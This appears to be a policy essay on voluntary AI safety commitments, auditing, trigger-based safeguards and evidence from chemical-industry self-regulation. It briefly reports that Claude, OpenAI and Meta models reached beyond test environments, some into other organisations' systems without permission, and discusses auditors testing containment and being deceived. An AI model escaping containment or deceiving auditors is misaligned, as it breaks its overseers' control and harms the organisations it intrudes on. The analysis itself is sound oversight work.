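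A company that misses a deadline might still face consequences. The White House could name it publicly, and the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might investigate if the company advertised an audit that never took place. On 4 October, the president announced a task force that would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. That period ends around 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline, so the report could list which signatories met each deadline, though its stated subject doesn't require this.

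### Why "hire an auditor" is a weak milestone

Two developers could both meet a milestone of hiring an external auditor by 31 December, yet arrange very different audits. One might sign a short contract with a firm to review its chatbot's answers about chemical weapons, with no date for a report. The other might hire a firm to examine its training runs, test environments and incident logs, and to report in April.

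If the milestone were instead "complete an external audit and publish its scope by 30 June 2027", the first developer could no longer comply by signing a contract. The published scope would also show its customers that the auditor had looked at only one topic in one product. Outsiders could then do some of the checking, using evidence that the current milestone doesn't require.

An audit's scope is easier to publish than its full findings, which might describe security holes the company hasn't fixed yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that companies and auditors publish summaries or edited reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the complete versions. A published scope doesn't show whether the auditor did good work or whether the company fixed the problems the auditor found. A stronger milestone would also set a deadline for the company to respond to the findings.

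A company has to hire an auditor before it can complete an audit, and 28 days was too short to do much more. The hiring deadline would be a reasonable first stage, but the schedule has no second stage.

### Who is qualified to audit?

The Accord leaves this open. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the text does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She also warns that customers may take a narrow report as approval of the whole system.

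Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules on qualifications. But National Law Review lists the same gaps she does, and adds that the Accord does not set testing methods or require companies to publish audit reports.

One difficulty is that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

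Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors. The signatories could voluntarily adopt such a standard instead of waiting to agree on one of their own. Desai warns that if audits become too expensive for smaller developers, much of the market will go without them.

### What can an auditor conclude?

Two qualified auditors can reach conclusions of very different strength if one has more access than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

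At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the organisation. Depending on the level, the information could include a model's internal workings and training process, how the company allocates computing power, its decision records and interviews with staff.

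AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would make fewer assumptions and assess all relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents can't reach the internet during dangerous tests. An AAL-1 auditor might try to break out of one test environment that the company has set up, and conclude that that environment contained the attempt. An AAL-2 auditor might also read internal incident records, question engineers and look at how other teams run their tests, which could justify a conclusion about the company's usual practice. An AAL-4 auditor could also rule out a hidden project that runs under different rules, which neither of the other two could do.

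The levels make natural stages, so a programme could require AAL-1 in its first year and AAL-2 in its second. A company that published its level would show outsiders how far it had got. A programme should not set deadlines for AAL-3 or AAL-4 yet, because nobody knows how to reach them. The paper instead recommends that the leading companies run early pilots with auditors, researchers and governments.

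### How much can AI change during one stage?

The most serious objection to phased programmes is that AI may change faster than the stages do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, then over a stage of *S* months it grows by a factor of:

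2^(*S* / *D*)

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold over a one-year stage and 512-fold over a three-year phase-in. If models can handle 16-hour tasks at the start, they would handle 128-hour tasks after one year, which is about three working weeks. After three years they would handle 8,192-hour tasks, or roughly four working years. Requirements written at the start might be of little use for the models available by then.

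Four months is a reasonable middle estimate of the doubling time, but the uncertainty is large. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024 and at about seven months over 2019–2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which counts tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months.

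| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | About 5,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |

The three-year figures extrapolate far beyond anything METR has measured. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure can't show whether the fast trend has continued among the newest models. Progress could also slow.

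A longer time horizon is also not the same as greater danger. A model that can work alone for three weeks is not necessarily eight times as harmful as one that can work for two days, although it may be able to do some harmful things that the earlier model couldn't. I expect the objection to apply mainly to technical requirements, such as which tests to run and how to contain an agent. A rule that each company must keep an incident log, or that its board must read the auditor's report, should last much longer.

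Even at the slowest rate in the table, though, the time horizon grows 35-fold over three years, so a three-year programme that never revises its technical requirements is hard to defend.

### Triggers instead of dates

One reply is to let a model's abilities decide when a requirement begins, as in the UK government's "responsible capability scaling". Holden Karnofsky makes the case for this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The promise is that if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place, or the developer delays the model. In his main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y includes safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting that help. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal connection to a company that uses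 such commitments.)

People can agree on a trigger for a safeguard without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year wants the safeguard soon, and someone who thinks it is 20 years away can accept the same promise because it will cost little until then. With a calendar deadline, they would have to settle that disagreement first. The deadline would also come too late if progress is faster than expected, and if progress is slower, companies would pay for safeguards before they need them.

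Dates have some advantages over triggers. Developers and critics may argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not about whether a date has passed. Companies can also budget for a date. And a trigger depends on tests that the developer often runs itself, so a developer that tests badly, or stops testing, may never discover that its model has crossed the threshold.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a developer tests its models every *T* months and needs *L* months to build a safeguard. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one test, so the developer learns that it has crossed the line only *T* months later and then needs another *L* months. To have the safeguard ready in time, the trigger must be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of:

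2^((*T* + *L*) / *D*)

With tests every two months, six months to build the safeguard and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 4. If the danger begins when models can complete 100-hour tasks, the trigger should be set at 25 hours, or at about 15 hours if the doubling time is 89 days. Real dangers don't follow task length this neatly, and some abilities may appear suddenly, so these figures are more useful for comparing schedules than for setting a threshold. Still, if testing or engineering is slower, the trigger has to be earlier.

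Triggers also work only if developers keep their promise to delay. A developer can rewrite that promise when a rival is close, as Anthropic's change to its pause pledge in February 2026 illustrates. Developers that agree to hold models back together may face problems under competition law. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

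### Keeping the requirements up to date

Shorter stages help too. If designers want the time horizon to no more than double within a stage, and it doubles every four months, each stage should last four months at most. The Accord's last deadline falls 124 days after the signing, only two days over this limit. The schedule's weakness is that it includes nothing after that deadline except whatever the companies put in their roadmaps.

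Stages can only be so short, because people need time to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year defining what its members would share, long enough for three doublings. If the requirements change every four months, a company may spend more time preparing for the next stage than carrying out the current one, and an auditor may finish its report after the rules have changed.

Scheduled revision probably suits most technical requirements better. Members keep the same general duty, such as testing for dangerous cyber abilities before release, while the coordinating body updates the tests every six months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 between revisions. Audits need a similar arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions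 no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and automatically monitor the parts of a system that change quickly.

A gradual introduction is hard to justify for the gravest risks. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Developers already knew about this danger, so a minimum rule on isolating dangerous tests could have applied from the day of the signing. The signatories instead gave themselves until 31 January to put minimum standards in place. An immediate rule would have been cruder, but they could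 have improved it later.

A better schedule for the Accord might combine these approaches. The dates and penalties below are hypothetical. The coordinating body could be the Frontier Model Forum, through which the signatories have agreed to coordinate, or the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start.

| When | Requirement | Evidence and checker | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
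| Immediately | Isolate agents from outside systems during dangerous tests | The company stores test records and an auditor later samples them | The company stops the tests until it fixes the fault |
| 31 January 2027 | Publish minimum standards for internal controls | The coordinating body checks the published text | The body names the company |
| 30 June 2027 | Complete an AAL-1 audit and publish its scope | The board receives the full report and the coordinating body checks the published scope | The company loses access to information that other members share |
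| 30 June 2028 | Complete an AAL-2 audit, if the company is close to the state of the art | As above | As above |
| Every six months | Update the tests and capability thresholds | The coordinating body publishes a dated version with reasons | An outside panel sets them instead |
| When a model crosses a threshold | Put the agreed safeguards in place before release | An auditor confirms the test result and the safeguards | The company does not release the model |

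The first four requirements take money and staff time, but they needn't delay a well-run company's next model by much. The last one could delay a finished model for months while a rival sells its own. It would also be the hardest to enforce in a voluntary programme, because neither the coordinating body nor the other members could stop a company from releasing the model anyway.

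## Have AI companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments?

AI companies have only partly kept their earlier voluntary commitments. Since 2023, they have published many of the documents they promised, but they have given much less evidence that they protect their models from theft or let outsiders check their work. Four leading developers have also weakened the promise that could cost them the most, which was to hold back a model they could not make safe.

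### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- "red-team" their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour, with testers from inside and outside the company
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
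- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training), because a thief who has the weights can run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose
- research AI's risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand the technology

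The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by 31 December 2024. A company scored one point on a question if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 75.6%. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the scoring involved a fair amount of judgement. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and blamed many of them on vague wording in the commitments.

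| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The study lists Adobe's score as 37%, but its averages for several groups of companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. Wang and colleagues published a shortened report of the same study in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. That report isn't separate evidence, and its abstract gives the average as 54%.

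Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The lower one fits their other results, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each. That leaves one each for Google and Amazon, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

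The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

Companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of that half passed automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Without the four questions on this topic, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

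A zero in this study does not show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights well but say little about it because the details could help a thief. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, since several companies that promised to protect model weights mostly don't develop models.

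The scoring could also be generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they had shared anything there. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure how much evidence a company has published that it kept its commitments, and are only a rough guide to whether it kept them.

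MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern in an earlier check that used different evidence. A year after the first pledges, it asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and marking AI-generated content, but less progress on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as success and require each company to publish a progress report, for instance after six months. The White House Accord of 2026 sets dates but still doesn't require companies to publish evidence that they met them.

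### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next major pledge did have a deadline. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, Europe and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it would not develop or deploy that model.

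Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, when the next summit opened in Paris.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an index of companies that have published safety frameworks. The count closest to the deadline comes from an undated copy. That copy is probably from early 2025, because it still lists xAI's framework as a draft and OpenAI's as a beta version.

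| Date of count | Published a framework | Published something related | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (probable date) | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

A little over half of the signatories met the deadline or came close to it. The two companies in the middle column are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia was the only company to move out of the last column during 2025. In December, METR still listed 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having no framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

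Latecomers may have felt little pressure in Paris. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that speakers there emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, which raised doubts about the future of the Seoul goals.

### What do the frameworks contain?

A company can publish a framework that leaves out much of what it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds that would trigger new safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight give conditions for halting its development, but these are not the same companies. Checking METR's lists against each other shows how few signatories had a framework with all the main parts:

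| Stage reached by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 |
| Also gave conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. A company could in principle define intolerable risk without using capability thresholds, so the last two rows may be slightly too strict.

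Even a framework with every part can be too vague to enforce. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks. One concerns the threshold in OpenAI's first framework for models that give "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Experts could disagree about whether a model had crossed that threshold, and therefore about whether OpenAI had broken its promise by releasing it.

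*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the twelve frameworks and similarly concludes that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. The median score is low, at about 18%, but a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. A typical company could therefore triple its score without waiting for new research.

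### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including answers from the five companies that completed a survey. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade. The table combines these grades with the Institute's record of what each company had signed and published.

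| Company | Signed Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

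Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, has the same grades as Alibaba Cloud, which did not. xAI published a framework, but the experts found that nobody at the company has a defined authority to act on it, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The index contains less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their policies, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

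One of OpenAI's answers shows that a framework can miss the risks of internal use. The company disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had used it widely. The testing may still have protected the public, but it came too late to prevent any accident during that internal use. No other company explained how its outside testing relates to internal use, so OpenAI may not be the worst in this respect.

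Readers have several reasons to treat the grades with caution. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Two indicators also favour companies that cooperate or agree with the graders' side of the debate. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That call is a political position, and a company could reject it while testing its models thoroughly.

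Small changes in grades between editions of the index mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and one sentence in the index still lists its grade as C+. The panel also gained a member between editions, and the Institute added two indicators on safety incidents and military use. The trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

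### Chinese commitments and the Hiroshima reports

Seventeen Chinese developers made their own safety commitments in 2024 through an industry alliance. According to Pistillo, they promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risks throughout a system's development and use. METR points readers to a Carnegie Endowment article on how closely these promises mirror the Seoul commitments.

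It is difficult to tell whether the companies have kept their commitments, because a promise to manage risks internally doesn't oblige a company to publish how it does so. None of the three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index had published a safety framework by June 2026, and only Z.ai answered the survey. But Chinese companies work under binding national laws and local rules, and may explain their safety work to officials instead of the public. The index credits Z.ai with some arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba Cloud with safety work by its model developers and its security team.

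Outside checks might show whether companies have kept their commitments. The World Internet Conference, whose report had contributors from Chinese companies and a state research institute, recommends that countries coordinate verification so that people can check, compare and track safety commitments over time.

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began, relies on disclosure. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a detailed questionnaire for the OECD about seven areas of their work, including how they assess risks, secure their systems and manage incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so researchers can compare how different companies say they handle the same problem, as OECD staff did in a September 2025 report.

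Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a report by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries but had not. Neither had the three Chinese companies, though they are based outside the G7.

Publication lets journalists and researchers look for false or empty answers, and a company that gives one risks its reputation. That is a weaker check than an audit, because a reader usually can't see inside the company. A company can also answer honestly that it does very little. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The answer was useful to outsiders, but it did not make anyone safer until OpenAI changed its practice. (It announced its new incident reports that September.)

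### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause developing its models if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

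The pledge had lasted 29 months. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 provide for updates, so frequent revision isn't by itself a sign of bad faith. Replacing an old test with a better one doesn't break the promise, but version 3.0 reduced what the company had promised to do.

According to Semafor's title, the immediate reason was to avoid slowing development. There is also a safety argument for the change, which is the problem described in the race models. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival carried on, the public would still face the rival's model, and the most capable system might belong to a company with weaker safeguards. Anthropic hasn't ruled out pausing. According to the Future of Life Institute, both Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would support the option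 of a slowdown or pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on identical terms that others could verify.

The experts behind the AI Safety Index recommend that Anthropic reverse the change. One judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If a developer may relax its safeguards whenever a competitor has weaker ones, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone. The experts found the same tendency elsewhere:

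- OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.
- Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta has also backed away from its commitments to pause.

These are four of the six companies whose frameworks, as of December 2025, had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The index does not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

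In a stag hunt, a promise that depends on competitors could still work, because they would know that the company will cooperate if they do. But the companies would need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, and the Future of Life Institute points out that their proposals leave all of this undefined. No company has offered to go first either, and in Granovetter's threshold model, no firm ever starts if every firm waits for at least one other.

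The retreat is also hard to reconcile with the commitments that Anthropic and the others signed in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, and Freshfields' summary includes no exception for companies with a close competitor. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it could technically comply by raising them.

The timing is also a concern, because a promise to pause barely constrains a company until it can build a dangerous model. The pledge disappeared at about the time it might have started to matter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, then released a successor with added safeguards to the public in June. A company can therefore show restraint without a pledge, but outsiders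 have less reason to count on it the next time.

Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), concludes from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement ready. That seems right for promises to pause. It is less true of publication, since according to the same index, companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached.

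### Did the pledges change what companies did?

Companies that kept a promise might have done the same thing without making it. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues note that companies have a clear market incentive to do this because customers want to know what a product can do.

The study's strongest pattern is that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, while other companies scored 41%. The first seven signatories also did better than those that joined in September 2023, averaging 69% against 45%. Those seven were the Forum's six members and Inflection, which scored only 37%. One company is weak evidence, but its result suggests that signing early was not enough. The Forum may have helped its members, for instance through its technical reports on how to carry out commitments. But the gap could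 have other causes. The six members are also among the richest developers and had the most public attention, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already matched the pledges better.

Wang and colleagues' study reports only the signatories' average score after the pledge, which was 53%. To estimate the pledge's effect, a researcher would also need their average from before it, and both scores for similar companies that never signed. Suppose the signatories' average had risen from 30% to 53% while the other companies' average rose from 25% to 40%. The signatories would have gained 23 percentage points and the others 15, so the pledge might explain the difference of 8 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

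Only two of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index did not sign the Seoul commitments. By June 2026, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the non-signatories had. If signing had no bearing on which five companies published, there would still be a one in six chance that all five were signatories. Whether a company is based in China predicts publication better. Five of the six companies based elsewhere had published a framework, and none of the three Chinese companies had.

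The Seoul commitments cannot be the original reason two of the leading developers adopted frameworks, because Anthropic published its framework eight months before the summit and OpenAI published its own five months before. The commitments may instead have spread the idea from these early adopters to companies that would otherwise have waited. Around the deadline, eleven signatories had a framework, and only one more published in the rest of 2025. This burst and lull would fit a deadline that pushed willing companies to finish, but it would look much the same if all the willing companies had happened to publish by then.

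## When does voluntary participation improve safety?

Voluntary programmes can improve safety, but the best-studied ones have done so less often than their members' results suggest. The chemical industry offers better evidence than AI does. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from individual plants, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with similar companies that never joined, a comparison that is missing for the AI pledges.

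Most of this research is about Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry's trade association, and 33/50, a chemical programme run by the EPA. A 2016 pledge by twenty carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard is a useful contrast because anyone could check whether they kept it.

### Who joins, and what would they have done anyway?

Comparing members with outsiders is not enough to show what a programme achieved, because companies choose whether to join. The difference between the two groups has two parts:

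gap between members and outsiders = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed without it

Suppose a programme's members cut their pollution by 30% and outsiders cut theirs by 20%. The programme's effect depends on what members would have done without it, which is called the counterfactual. The programme accounts for 2 percentage points of the members' cut if they were careful companies that would have cut 28% anyway, but 18 points if they were laggards that would have cut only 12%. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

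In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox reported that the first members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. They also polluted more than other companies of their size and line of business. A dirty company can gain a lot by joining, since it can learn from cleaner members and, after an accident, cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call the second use a "smoke screen", which works only while outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

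### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required every member to adopt it.

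The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified which procedures and staff companies should have, but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any by the time of King and Lenox's study.

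King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and tracked whether its actual emissions moved above or below the prediction over time.

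Members improved more slowly than outsiders, who sped up after the programme began while members kept to about their earlier pace. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make members better.

That second test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined late or left early. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the draft of a later study, makes this criticism and adds that the available figures on plants' output were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

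Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so a report covering only members could have made Responsible Care look successful. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such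 reasons turn out cleaner than similar plants, the programme probably caused the difference.

Plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Emissions were falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the gap equals nearly four years of lost progress. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't spread to its others, for example from Dow's engineers in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana, which may be wrong. The estimate also changed as the study developed. No version of the analysis in the draft found a reduction at members' plants, and only some versions found an increase, of 7–9% in air pollution per employee. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it raised pollution.

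### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found a more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, gave an estimate of only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year.

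These results depend heavily on the counterfactual, because members actually had more accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study, gives the raw rates. An accident counted if it killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and outsiders' plants had 1.12, a gap of 0.47. The formula above shows roughly what each estimate implies:

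| Method | Observed gap | Effect of the programme | Gap without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.47 | −2.99 | 3.46 |
| Matched plants | 0.47 | −0.66 | 1.13 |

The main estimate implies that, without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had about four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The matched estimate implies about twice as many, which is easier to believe because members tended to run larger and dirtier plants. However, matching can only adjust for differences that the researchers measured.

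The main estimate has other problems. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in fatal accidents is not significant at all. The model's estimates of what would have happened without the programme are also inconsistent. Members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 of just the kinds that the programme's codes and process-safety rules are meant to prevent. Responsible Care probably did reduce accidents between 1988 and 2001, but by much less than 69%.

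Even the smaller estimate would be worth having. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that it avoided losses of $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue in their presentation that one programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because the two goals cost companies different amounts and bring them different rewards. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and raises its insurance and liability costs. Managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, and workers have an obvious interest in helping them. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from it if the law allows the emissions. Responsible Care may only have reminded executives to take steps that were already profitable.

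### What did outside certification change?

From 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed members' procedures but did not carry out audits. When a campaign group tested members' openness in 1998, only 25% of their plants were willing and able to share information the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) recounts this history. The association approved compulsory outside certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to be certified by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years.

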